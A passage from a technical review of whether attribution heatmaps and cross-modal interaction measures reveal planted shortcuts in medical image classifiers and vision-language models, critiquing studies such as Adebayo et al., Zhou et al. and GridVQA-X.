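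Their own method makes the rest of the image useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species, kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. A model that looks only at the birds then has an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r).$$

At $r=0.5$ the birds carry no information about the label. Zhou and colleagues then added an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label was positive. A model that reaches 95% accuracy on these data must be using the watermark, barring a negligible chance of luck on the test set. It may also be using the watermark's absence as evidence for the negative label. A correct attribution map for an unmarked image can therefore highlight an empty area, and Zhou and colleagues include the whole area where a watermark could appear in the region they count as correct.

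Flipping labels at random gives strong ground truth but an odd task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, kept the real labels and measured the reliance instead. Let $j$ be the label that goes with the shortcut, $\hat y(x)$ the model's label for a clean image, and $\hat y(x^+)$ its label for the same image with the shortcut added. Their spurious score is

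$$P\big(\hat y(x^+)=j \;\big|\; \hat y(x)\neq j\big).$$

In the enlarged-heart example, a score of 0.9 would mean that pasting in the tag turns 90% of the model's "no" answers into "yes". The paper calls a model spurious if its score is above 0.85 for one of the planted signals, and normal if its score is below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

A high spurious score shows that the tag can override the rest of the image, but not that the model ignores the anatomy when anatomy and tag agree. The reference map in this study nevertheless attributes the prediction entirely to the tag, so a map that doesn't quite match it could still be faithful.

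The most direct way to check whether a classifier relies on a shortcut is to test individual images. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) evaluated explanations only on X-rays whose predicted label changed when the shortcut was added or removed. This shows that the shortcut mattered for every image tested, but it excludes X-rays in which an enlarged heart would have led the classifier to answer "yes" even without the shortcut.

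### Maps of a visible tag

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues covers three tasks: assigning a child's hand X-ray to one of five age groups, from infancy to after puberty (12,282 training images); grading arthritis in knee X-rays on a five-point scale (5,778 training images); and telling ten dog breeds apart. The planted signals were a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the researchers added the tag to the pre-puberty images.

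They compared heatmaps from spurious and normal models using four measures:

- K-SSD, the known spurious signal detection measure, is the similarity between a spurious model's map for an image with the shortcut and a reference map that marks only the shortcut. A high value is good.
- CCM, the cause-for-concern measure, is the similarity between a spurious and a normal model's maps for an image without the shortcut. A high value means that nothing in the map would alert a user who had only clean images.
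- FAM, the false alarm measure, is the similarity between the two models' maps for an image with the shortcut. A high value means that the map looks much the same whether or not the model relies on it.
- FAM-GT compares the normal model's map for an image with the shortcut to the reference map. A high value means that the map marks a shortcut the model isn't using.

Each similarity score is measured by SSIM, a standard index of how alike two images look, on which identical images score 1. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

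The four methods tested were the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation passes gradients backwards through the network but discards the negative ones at each ReLU.

| Task | Method | K-SSD, tag | FAM-GT, tag | FAM, tag | CCM, tag | K-SSD, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
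| Hand X-rays | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Knee X-rays | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
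| | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Dog breeds | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

On hand X-rays, K-SSD for the tag is between 0.65 and 0.81, so the maps do mark a tag that the model relies on. But FAM-GT is above 0.4 for every method on every task, so the maps also mark the tag when the model ignores it. A bright tag on such a map is therefore very weak evidence that the model uses it. An auditor needs a clear gap between the two scores. The gap is 0.09 to 0.21 on hand X-rays and nearly vanishes on dog breeds, where the plain gradient matched the reference slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71).

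Guided backpropagation has the highest K-SSD on all three tasks, and also the highest FAM-GT. The 2020 study may explain this. It found that some methods of this type give much the same map after experimenters reset the network's upper layers to random values, so their maps depend heavily on the image and only partly on what the model has learned. A tag's sharp edges stand out in such a map whether or not the model relies on the tag.

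Sun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on the enlarged-heart task itself. Using CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays, they planted a tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted obstruction across the bottom of the image. They added the shortcut to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the X-rays with enlarged hearts and to none of the others. The test data had the same proportions, so relying on the shortcut would not lower test accuracy. The models seemed to improve as more of the enlarged-heart X-rays contained the shortcut, and at 100% they separated the two classes almost perfectly.

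One measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the shortcut's pixels that fall within the top 10% of attribution scores. The other is the correlation between the attribution maps for the same X-ray with and without the shortcut, which should be low if the shortcut changed the classifier's answer. Guided backpropagation had about the same confounder sensitivity whether or not the training data contained the shortcut.

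In this comparison, Sun and colleagues expect a sensitivity of zero for a model trained on clean data. But zero would be the wrong target if they also restricted that test to X-rays whose label flipped, because the tag did influence the model's answer on those X-rays.

SHAP did best among the post-hoc methods in their study. It was extremely good at finding tags but struggled with the bright lines. Sun and colleagues put this down to their version of SHAP hiding whole groups of neighbouring pixels, since one group can cover a small tag completely. Attri-Net gave the most balanced results, but it is a classifier rather than a post-hoc method. It first produces a map for each disease and then computes its answer from those maps. In the example images, only Attri-Net showed the bright lines recognisably. This may be an argument for building models differently, but it doesn't help someone auditing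 an existing VLM.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, compared attribution methods with a simple edge detector. They planted trojans, which are triggers that make a model give a particular wrong answer. A smiley-face patch, for example, made the model label pictures as bullfrogs 95.8% of the time. They computed maps with 16 attribution methods for images that contained a patch, and measured how well each map correlated with the patch's position. Most of the methods struggled to beat the edge detector, even though the researchers had blurred the patches' edges.

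### How much attribution the shortcut receives

A map can mark the tag and still give most of its scores to other things. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured the share of total attribution that falls inside the region $F$ where the artefact can appear:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i|s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. When the birds carry no information, this should be close to 100%. They trained 100 models with five kinds of artefact (blur around the edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise, and a watermark) and analysed the 70% of runs that exceeded 95% accuracy.

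None of the five methods came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A map of pure noise would score 40% there, so SHAP covered about half the distance between noise and a perfect score. Its success varied a lot with the type of artefact. This version of SHAP works from gradients, while the one Sun and colleagues used hides groups of pixels, so the two sets of results agree less than the shared name suggests.

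They also looked for a dose-response relationship, in which attribution to the artefact rises as the model relies on it more. Accuracy could improve during training only if the model used the artefact more. The share of SHAP attribution that fell on watermarks rose steadily with accuracy, but for most other combinations of method and artefact the trend was weak or noisy. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a better result for a different technique, which traces a prediction back to influential training images. As a planted patch became more common in the training data, a growing share of the most important pixels fell inside it.

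When $r$ is above 0.5, the birds become informative again, so the artefact's correct share of the credit is no longer 100%. Zhou and colleagues calculate this share using the Shapley value, with accuracy as the payout and the artefact and the rest of the image as the two players. For a nearly perfect model, the artefact's share must be at least $1.5-r$, so if 80% of the labels are genuine, it should receive at least 70% of the credit. SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values, but it followed this pattern only for watermarks and not for the other artefacts.

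Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the artefacts were, changing the font size of the watermark and the strength of the others while keeping the models' accuracy high. SHAP did better on more visible watermarks, and no method was reliable on faint artefacts. An auditor can often spot a large watermark without software, so a heatmap would be most useful for the faint ones.

Their experiment on attention is relevant to VLMs, for which attention maps are common. They randomly relabelled beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in the positive ones and "a" in the negative ones, so that only the articles indicated the label. The model was over 97% accurate, but the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention. The model was a small recurrent network, so the figures may not carry over to transformers, but they show how little attention a decisive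 word can receive.

### A feature that was never in the training data

FAM-GT tests for false alarms with models that don't respond much to the tag. In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a feature that the model had never seen. They trained a small network to distinguish circles from squares, then added a bright pixel to the top left corner of the squares in the test images only, so the model could not have learned the pixel as a shortcut. If an explanation highlights the pixel, they take this as a sign of "explanatory inversion", meaning that the method justifies the output after the fact instead of tracing how the input led to it.

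They measure this with an inversion score,

$$\mathrm{IS}=\sqrt{\frac{R^2+(1-F)^2}{2}},$$

where $R$ is the correlation between changes in the attribution scores and changes in the output, and $F$ is higher when the scores favour features whose removal changes the output. Adding the pixel raised the score, in percentage points, from 46.4 to 62.8 for SHAP, from 53.8 to 62.1 for LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the image), from 44.0 to 54.4 for integrated gradients and from 45.6 to 58.4 for occlusion. Their proposed fix perturbs each feature slightly and reduces its score if the attribution fluctuates while the prediction stays the same. Across images, tables and text, it made the increase smaller by 1.8 points on average, which is a modest gain.

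These figures probably do not measure what the name suggests. A network can respond to a bright pixel it never saw in training, because its filters react to bright pixels. Occlusion can highlight the corner only if covering it changed the output, so a highlight there shows that the network responded to the corner. It is also strange to penalise $R$, because a faithful attribution should often change when the output does. The experiment shows that explanations can shift when something irrelevant appears in an image, but not how much of the shift comes from the explanation method rather than the network.

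### Blur

All four methods in the 2022 study did badly on blur. The spurious model's maps scored only 0.13 to 0.35 on K-SSD, which measures similarity to the correct answer, even though the blur covered only the background and Adebayo and colleagues knew exactly where it was. On hand X-rays, the false-alarm measure (FAM), which compares the spurious model's maps with the normal model's, was about 0.5, so the spurious model's maps looked more like the normal model's than like the correct answer.

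Part of this may come from the similarity measure. The reference map for blur is a large, continuous region, while gradient maps tend to be sparse and concentrated along edges. A method could therefore assign the background the right share of the total attribution and still differ greatly from the reference map. Sun and colleagues similarly noticed that sparse and dense explanations suit shortcuts of different sizes and shapes. The 2022 paper is also inconsistent. Another table in its appendix appears to report the same comparison for blurred hand X-rays, but with values from 0.49 to 0.92. The low figures match the paper's conclusions, but this discrepancy makes the size of the failure less certain.

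The failure is probably not due to SSIM alone. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of attribution instead, and the methods they tested also did worse on most other artefacts than on watermarks.

### Images without the shortcut

An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may have only images without it. CCM is meant to represent this situation, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the CCM results that the methods fail to reveal an unknown shortcut.

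A high CCM doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful, because the model may not be using the shortcut on that image. If the model relies on the bones when an image has no tag, a faithful map should show the bones. It would resemble a normal model's map because the two models process that image in similar ways. A high CCM still means that the map does little to help an auditor detect the shortcut.

The CCM values are also hard to interpret without a comparison between two normal models that started from different random seeds. For three of the four methods, the values are between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale. A CCM of 0.37 could therefore be a warning that the spurious model's maps did look different, or it could be noise, since two normal models might differ just as much.

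Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested the measures on artificial heatmaps of known quality. The ideal heatmap marked a planted stripe perfectly, and the random one was pure noise. The ideal map had a K-SSD of 1.000 and a CCM of 0.991, while the noise had 0.965 and 0.996. SSIM values clearly depend heavily on how the images and maps look, and the rule that 0.75 is "high" doesn't carry over from one setup to another. In the 2020 study, the score also depended on the reference mask. The VarGrad method scored 0.075 against a plain mask of the background and 0.98 against a mask weighted by VarGrad's own map of an empty background.

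Cardozo and colleagues instead test whether the explanations contain any information about the shortcut. For each type of shortcut, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models. They then trained a second classifier on explanations from 70 of each to predict which kind of model an explanation came from. The explainer divergence score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

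Random heatmaps scored 0.512 on this test. Heatmaps from integrated gradients scored 0.72 to 0.83 on a dataset of simple flat shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on a dataset of three-dimensional shapes. On the three-dimensional shapes, accuracy was at least 98% even for images that had no shortcut and belonged to classes that never had one. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these heatmaps that a person could use to identify which kind of model had produced them.

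So the maps contained more information than CCM suggests, but in a form that people can't use. The test also favored the maps, because the second classifier learned from 140 models labeled as spurious or not, and the planted shortcut was always the same. An auditor who has one hospital model and doesn't know what is wrong with it has no such training set. The classifier may also have picked up general side effects of training on contaminated images, which would show that a model was different without identifying the shortcut.

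An attribution map can sometimes reveal a shortcut even when the shortcut is missing from the image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier for cars and cats whose training pictures of cars had a small white square in the top left corner. On test images without the square, the peak of the Grad-CAM map still fell in the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain gradient map. This fits Zhou and colleagues' point that a model can use the absence of a mark as evidence. Most auditors would wonder why a map highlighted an empty corner. But this clue depends on the mark always having been in the same place, and Zhou and colleagues generally found the absence of a watermark harder to detect than its presence.

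### What people conclude from the maps

Similarity scores do not measure how heatmaps affect a person's decision about a model. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw images, predictions and heatmaps, then rated whether they would recommend the model on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a normal model, the median ratings were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a model that relied on the background, they were 2, 2 and 3, respectively. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

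The 2022 study repeated this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues told one group explicitly about possible spurious signals and kept the other group blind to them. Participants saw either SmoothGrad heatmaps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions. One alternative was TCAV, which measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept that the user has chosen, such as "tag". The other ranked the training images that had most influenced the prediction. These are the median ratings:

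| Explanation | Normal model, blind | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, blind | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No explanation led the blind group to reject the spurious model. Even among participants who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected it, and TCAV tests specifically for the tag.

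However, the SmoothGrad heatmaps seem to have made blind participants hesitate about the spurious model. Their median rating for it was 3 with the heatmaps and 4 without any explanation, a statistically significant difference, and they still gave the normal model a 4. But a rating of 3 wouldn't stop a hospital from buying the model, and medians on a five-point scale are coarse. Without explanations, the warned participants rated the spurious model above the normal one, which suggests a fair amount of noise.

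### Known and unknown shortcuts

Adebayo and colleagues give conditions under which a heatmap can help confirm a visible shortcut. The image has to contain the suspected signal, and the map has to explain the class that the signal goes with. For the hospital tag, the auditor would use a tagged X-ray and map the score for "yes". Given their false-alarm results, the auditor should also compare the map with one from a model known to ignore the tag.

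The maps work best under these conditions, but an auditor who can meet them already suspects the tag. That auditor has little need for the maps, because they can run the model with and without the tag.

When the shortcut is unknown, the first difficulty is finding an image that contains it. Casper and colleagues planted each of their patches in only one of every 3,000 training images, and the model still learned it. If tagged X-rays were equally rare in the hospital's data, an auditor who looked at heatmaps for 100 random X-rays would have about a 3% chance of seeing a tag. Casper and colleagues argue that no method that works from an existing dataset can show how a model handles features the dataset lacks.

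Software can examine far more maps than a person can. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the importance of each image segment over many maps, and tests this method with a watermark added to pictures of zebras. When 25% of the training zebras had the watermark, the watermark ranked between second and third on average among 12 segments, while its effect on accuracy was only 3.6%. So the maps revealed the reliance on the watermark earlier than accuracy did. However, all the test images had the watermark, and the experimenters had chosen it as one of the 12 segments to track.

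*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides every image into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution, and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between models over a whole dataset, so segments don't have to be named in advance. The method requires other models for comparison, and it should work better for a tag that stays in one corner than for one that moves around. Automatic segmentation is another option, but when Adebayo and colleagues tried it on their planted signals, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

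Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before any real audit, which involves training a model that has to use a known feature and checking whether the chosen attribution method highlights it. A method that fails is not worth using on the real model. Passing is less informative, because success depends heavily on the type of shortcut. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a dry run with a hospital tag would have favoured SHAP, which had trouble with bright lines on the same kind of X-ray.

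## Experiments with shortcuts planted in image-and-text models

A hospital tag is a shortcut in the image alone, since it is visible whatever the question. VLMs can also take shortcuts in how they connect the question with the image. For example, a VLM might match the word "heart" to the heart in the image without comparing the heart's width with the chest's. To test whether an explanation reveals such a shortcut, researchers need a VLM that they know takes it and attribution methods that score image and text together.

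### Taking the interaction out of a model

The simplest model that uses both inputs gives the text a score, gives the image a score, and adds them: $f(t,v)=f_T(t)+f_V(v)$. In such a model, the image's contribution never depends on the question. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, introduced EMAP, which finds the additive model closest to a trained one. It runs the trained model on every combination of the $N$ texts and $N$ images in a test set, including pairs that don't belong together, and computes

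$$\hat f(t,v)=\frac1N\sum_{v'}f(t,v')+\frac1N\sum_{t'}f(t',v)-\frac1{N^2}\sum_{t',v'}f(t',v').$$

The first term is the text's average score across all the images, the second is the image's average score across all the texts, and the third is the overall average. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive scores come as close to the model's own in squared error. If accuracy falls when the additive scores replace the model's own, the interaction between text and image was improving the model's accuracy.

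Suppose a VLM gives these logits for "yes":

| Question | Device on the left | Device on the right |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the device on the left?" | 2 | −2 |
| "Is the device on the right?" | −2 | 2 |

Every row and column averages zero, so EMAP scores all four pairs zero and does no better than guessing. If the wording alone had determined the answer, with scores of 2 across one row and −2 across the other, EMAP would have reproduced the model's scores exactly.

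Hessel and Lee first tried EMAP on an artificial task that requires multiplying features of the two inputs. Removing the interaction between the inputs cut a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to guessing. It cut the accuracy of LXMERT, an early VLM, from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0, a question-answering benchmark balanced to make models combine image and text. But it made almost no difference on six of seven tasks that use social media posts, such as predicting sentiment or popularity. A VLM may therefore not combine image and text even when it can.

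*DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) applies the same decomposition to single answers. It splits the model into its additive part $\hat f$ and its interaction part $f-\hat f$, then runs LIME on each, varying the image and the text in turn, to produce four explanations. In one example, LXMERT answers "glass" to the question "What is the table made of?" The additive image map highlights a bottle, a wine glass and the table, all of which suggest glass, while the interaction map highlights only the table.

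An auditor could use this to look for a language prior. When LXMERT wrongly answered "glove" to one question, the interaction map highlighted the relevant bat, but the text's own contribution outweighed that of the interaction. In the X-ray example, a tag that pushes the model towards "yes" regardless of the question should appear in the additive image map.

Lyu and colleagues tested DIME on artificial data whose label depends on the sum of two lists of numbers plus their dot product. DIME's additive explanations correlated with the correct ones at about 0.98 and its interaction explanations at about 0.95. LIME, which doesn't separate the two, reached at most 0.70. This is fairly strong evidence, because the network was 97.3% accurate and had no obvious way to be that accurate without computing the sum and the product.

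The test on real VLMs is weaker. Changing the question hardly changed the additive image map but did change the interaction map. The additive image map can't depend on the question by definition, so this result mostly confirms that the software works as intended.

### Scoring patches, words and whole models

MultiSHAP estimates the interaction between each image patch and each word from a random sample of subsets of patches and words. It sets missing patches to zero and replaces missing words with a mask token. To summarise a model, *MultiSHAP* reports the sum of the positive scores divided by the sum of the absolute values of all scores. This share averages 0.515 on VQA 2.0 and 0.517 on a set of face photographs for diagnosing rare diseases. Pure noise around zero would give 0.5, so an auditor can learn very little from the summary, even if individual maps are informative.

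Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *MultiViz*, use a second derivative instead. They take the gradient of the output with respect to a word, add up its components, and then measure how this sum changes with each pixel:

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_{\text{word}}\,\partial x_{\text{pixel}}}.$$

For an additive model, this value is always zero. Liang and colleagues also argue that every interaction produces a nonzero value, which is false for networks with ReLU units. For inputs of 0 or 1, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ acts as a logical "and", equal to 1 only when both inputs are 1, yet its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. Transformers also multiply values in their attention layers, so the second derivative of a VLM won't be zero everywhere, but it may capture only part of the interaction.

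InterSHAP produces a single number for a model. Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, treat the whole image and the whole text as the two players and measure how much of the model's behaviour comes from their interaction. In the version that *MSCR* (2026) uses, $\Phi_{ij}$ is the absolute value of a contribution after averaging over the dataset. The terms with $i=j$ belong to one modality alone and the others to the interaction:

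$$\text{InterSHAP}=\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}\Phi_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\Phi_{ij}}.$$

For "Is the device on the left?", where the model needs both inputs, InterSHAP is 100%. For the request that mentions known cardiomegaly, it is 33%, even though either input is enough. Each modality's own contribution is 1 and the two interaction terms are −1/2 each, so taking absolute values gives $1/(1+1+1)$. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* keeps the sign and interprets negative values as redundancy. *MSCR* and *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) both cite higher InterSHAP scores as evidence that their training methods make models combine modalities better. An unsigned score isn't enough to show this, because it could also rise with redundancy.

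### What the task requires and what the model used

One way to test explanations of image-and-text models is to check whether they highlight the objects a question is about. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) did this in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, using computer-generated scenes of three to ten solid shapes on a plain grey surface. A small program generates each question and its answer, so the program also identifies the relevant objects. Their main measure, relevance mass accuracy, is the share of a heatmap's total score that falls on those objects.

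Each of 39,761 simple questions, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", has exactly one relevant object. For another 100,000 complex questions, Arras and colleagues found no unique way to define relevance, so they made several masks. One question refers to objects of the same size as a small brown sphere. The strictest mask covers only the sphere. The next adds the other small objects, and the loosest also includes everything shiny, because the program searches the shiny objects to find the sphere. The same heatmap could score well on one mask and badly on another.

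These masks are ground truth about which objects a correct solution involves, but a model can get the right answer in other ways. Arras and colleagues reduce this risk with an uninformative background and varied scenes, which makes their masks a reasonable reference for a model that solves the task properly. For a model that uses a shortcut, the masks could be wrong, just as a radiologist's box around the heart is wrong when the model used the tag.

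### Two models with the same architecture

In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) try to obtain ground truth about the model by training one VLM to reason about positions and another to take a shortcut. They generate grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" In this example, the red squares left of the circle are the targets, the blue circle is the anchor, and all other objects are distractors.

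The questions have up to three anchors, ask for either a number or a yes or no, and identify objects by shape, colour, or both (which Belsare and colleagues call "mixed"). Some questions involve no positions, such as "Is there any red circle?" or "Are there more red circles than blue pentagons?" The grids can be sparse or dense.

In the shortcut dataset, the generator never places a red square outside the region that the question describes, so counting all the red squares always gives the right answer. In the relational dataset, it also places red squares elsewhere, and counting them all gives the right answer only 36% of the time. When a question has several anchors, the generator tries to place a red square that satisfies every condition except one, so that a model can't safely ignore any anchor.

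Belsare and colleagues trained a separate copy of MDETR on each dataset. MDETR is a VLM that locates the objects a text mentions. Both copies first learned to draw boxes around the annotated objects and then to answer the questions.

The shortcut model was 100% accurate on its own dataset but only 49% accurate on the relational one. On sparse relational grids, it correctly answered 8% of mixed counting questions with two anchors and 14% of those with three. It still scored 100% on simple questions without positions. The relational model scored 98% or higher on every type of question.

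The shortcut model clearly doesn't work out the positions correctly. It is a little less certain that it counts all the matching objects, because low accuracy doesn't show which wrong answers it gave. If its wrong answers usually equalled the total number of red squares, that would confirm it. The yes-or-no questions give some support, because the model's accuracy on those involving positions was 46% to 62%, about what a model would get by saying "yes" whenever a matching object existed anywhere.

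### Different models on different images

Belsare and colleagues expected a faithful method to produce very different explanations for the two models. They report that MultiViz put about 44% of its relevance mass on the targets and anchors for both, and conclude that it cannot distinguish the models. MultiSHAP scored 0.689 for the shortcut model and 0.616 for the relational one, which they interpret as a sign that it favours shortcuts. They describe DIME's maps as too diffuse to be useful.

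Their plan had three scenarios: the relational model on relational grids, the shortcut model on shortcut grids, and the shortcut model on relational grids. The detailed tables in their appendix cover only the first two. These are the averages over all 19 types of question on sparse grids, where overlap is the area shared by the heatmap's highlighted region and the mask, divided by their combined area:

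| Method | Relevance mass, relational model | Relevance mass, shortcut model | Overlap, relational model | Overlap, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIME | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| MultiSHAP | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| MultiViz | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The relevance figures nearly match the headline ones, so the headline comparison seems to be between two models tested on different images. On the shortcut grids, the objects that the shortcut picks out are the correct targets. If the model counts all the red squares, and all of them are to the left of the circle, a faithful map should highlight exactly those squares. The shortcut model's score of 0.689 may therefore mean that the attribution method succeeded.

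Differences between the images alone could also produce the gap between MultiSHAP's scores. Suppose a method always spreads its attribution evenly over the red squares and the blue circle. On a relational grid with two red squares to the left of the circle and three elsewhere, half of the attribution falls on the targets and the anchor. On a shortcut grid with two red squares on the left and none elsewhere, all of it does, so the score doubles even though the method behaves the same way.

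The appendix results are consistent with this. For the 14 types of question that involve positions, MultiSHAP averages 0.57 for the relational model and 0.66 for the shortcut model. For the five types that don't, which require no misplaced red squares in either dataset, the averages are 0.75 and 0.74. Belsare and colleagues' own explanation, that Shapley-based scores suit simple matching better than spatial reasoning, would also predict this pattern. Comparing both models on the same relational grids would separate the two explanations. Adebayo and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they tested their spurious and normal classifiers on the same tagged X-rays.

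The MultiViz result is also less clear than the equal averages suggest, because differences between the models on individual question types cancel out. On sparse grids, for yes-or-no questions about whether an object exists, its relevance mass was 0.43 for the relational model and 0.25 for the shortcut model. For yes-or-no questions with two anchors identified by shape, it was 0.38 for the relational model and 0.52 for the shortcut model. These differences undermine the claim that MultiViz gives the same result for both models, but they don't show that it can detect the shortcut, since they may also come from the images. Its very low overlap is a stronger reason to distrust it as a guide to which objects the model used.

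Relevance mass is a poor measure of this shortcut in any case. The two models should differ most clearly on the blue circle, because moving it changes the correct count but shouldn't affect a model that counts every red square. But the mask includes both the circle and the targets, so a map that highlights only the targets gets a perfect relevance mass, and so does a map that highlights both. It would be more informative to score the circle separately and to check whether the words "left of" receive any relevance. The experimenters know much more about these two models than Arras and colleagues knew about theirs, but the masks still describe what the task requires.

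### Relevance on distractors

On relational grids, MultiSHAP highlighted every object that matched the target's description, including red squares on the wrong side of the circle. Belsare and colleagues count this as a failure, arguing that changing a distractor can't change the answer, so any method that gives it relevance is "verifiably unfaithful".

The premise holds only if the object is still a distractor after the change. The correct count goes up by one if a red square moves from the right of the circle to the left, or if a green square on the left turns red. To count correctly, a model has to check each red square's position before excluding it, and relevance on an excluded square could reflect that check. The loosest CLEVR-XAI mask includes such objects as relevant, so the same heatmap would score differently on the two benchmarks.

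Under MultiSHAP's definition, the excluded squares can correctly receive a nonzero score even if the model's spatial reasoning is perfect, because the score averages over many partly masked images. When the mask hides the blue circle, the image no longer shows which squares to count, so the model's output may depend on all of them. A method that only measured the effect of deleting an excluded square from the complete image should give that square a score near zero, because the deletion leaves the count unchanged.

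The sign of an attribution score also matters. *MultiSHAP* describes a VLM that correctly answers "no" to "Are both dogs white?" about a photograph of a white dog and a brown one. The white dog has negative interactions with the question because it is evidence for "yes". An excluded red square in GridVQA-X might get a negative score for a similar reason, but the relevance mass uses absolute values, so a negative score on a distractor counts against a method as much as a positive one.

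The training procedure could also make the two models' maps more alike than one would expect from their answers. Both models learned to locate annotated objects before they learned to answer questions. The shortcut model may therefore still detect the blue circle and carry information about it through its layers, even if that information has little effect on the answer. A gradient-based method could pick up some of this processing. How faithful the resulting map is would depend on how much the circle influences the output, which the experimenters could measure by moving the circle.

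### Interaction without spatial reasoning

With EMAP, Belsare and colleagues attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to interaction between image and text. They call this hallucinated synergy, because the model fails when it has to reason about positions. But the shortcut itself requires interaction, because the question specifies which objects to count and the image shows how many there are.

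For example, suppose the two questions in the earlier table of logits were replaced with "Is there any red square?" and "Is there any blue circle?", and the two X-rays with one grid that contains only red squares and another that contains only blue circles. A model that simply matches words to objects would produce the same four logits. EMAP would again reduce them all to zero, correctly showing that the answers depended entirely on interaction.

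A high EMAP or InterSHAP score therefore can't rule out this shortcut. This is a limitation for an auditor, but not an error in the estimate. Hessel and Lee acknowledge that EMAP can't identify the type of reasoning a task requires.

It is also unclear how Belsare and colleagues calculated the 60%. Their appendix describes EMAP's additive projection, but their main text describes EMAP as a different method that finds the smallest adversarial change that alters a classification. Hessel and Lee compare the accuracy of the original and projected models and don't define a percentage of predictive power.

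Belsare and colleagues also argue that a valid measure of interaction must rise as questions gain more anchors. On mixed counting questions, the relational model's EMAP score fell from 0.821 with one anchor to 0.673 with three, and its InterSHAP score fell from 0.921 to 0.629. But neither method's definition implies that its score should rise, because both measure how much of the output depends on combining image and text, not how many steps the combination takes.

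There may even be a good reason for the fall. Every additional anchor leaves less room on the grid for targets, so small counts become more common. On sparse grids with three anchors, the answer to 37% of mixed counting questions is 1. A model could learn from the length of the question that 1 is a good guess, which would increase the part of its output that depends on the text alone. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the score could fall in this way even if EMAP and InterSHAP work correctly.

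### From grids to large VLMs

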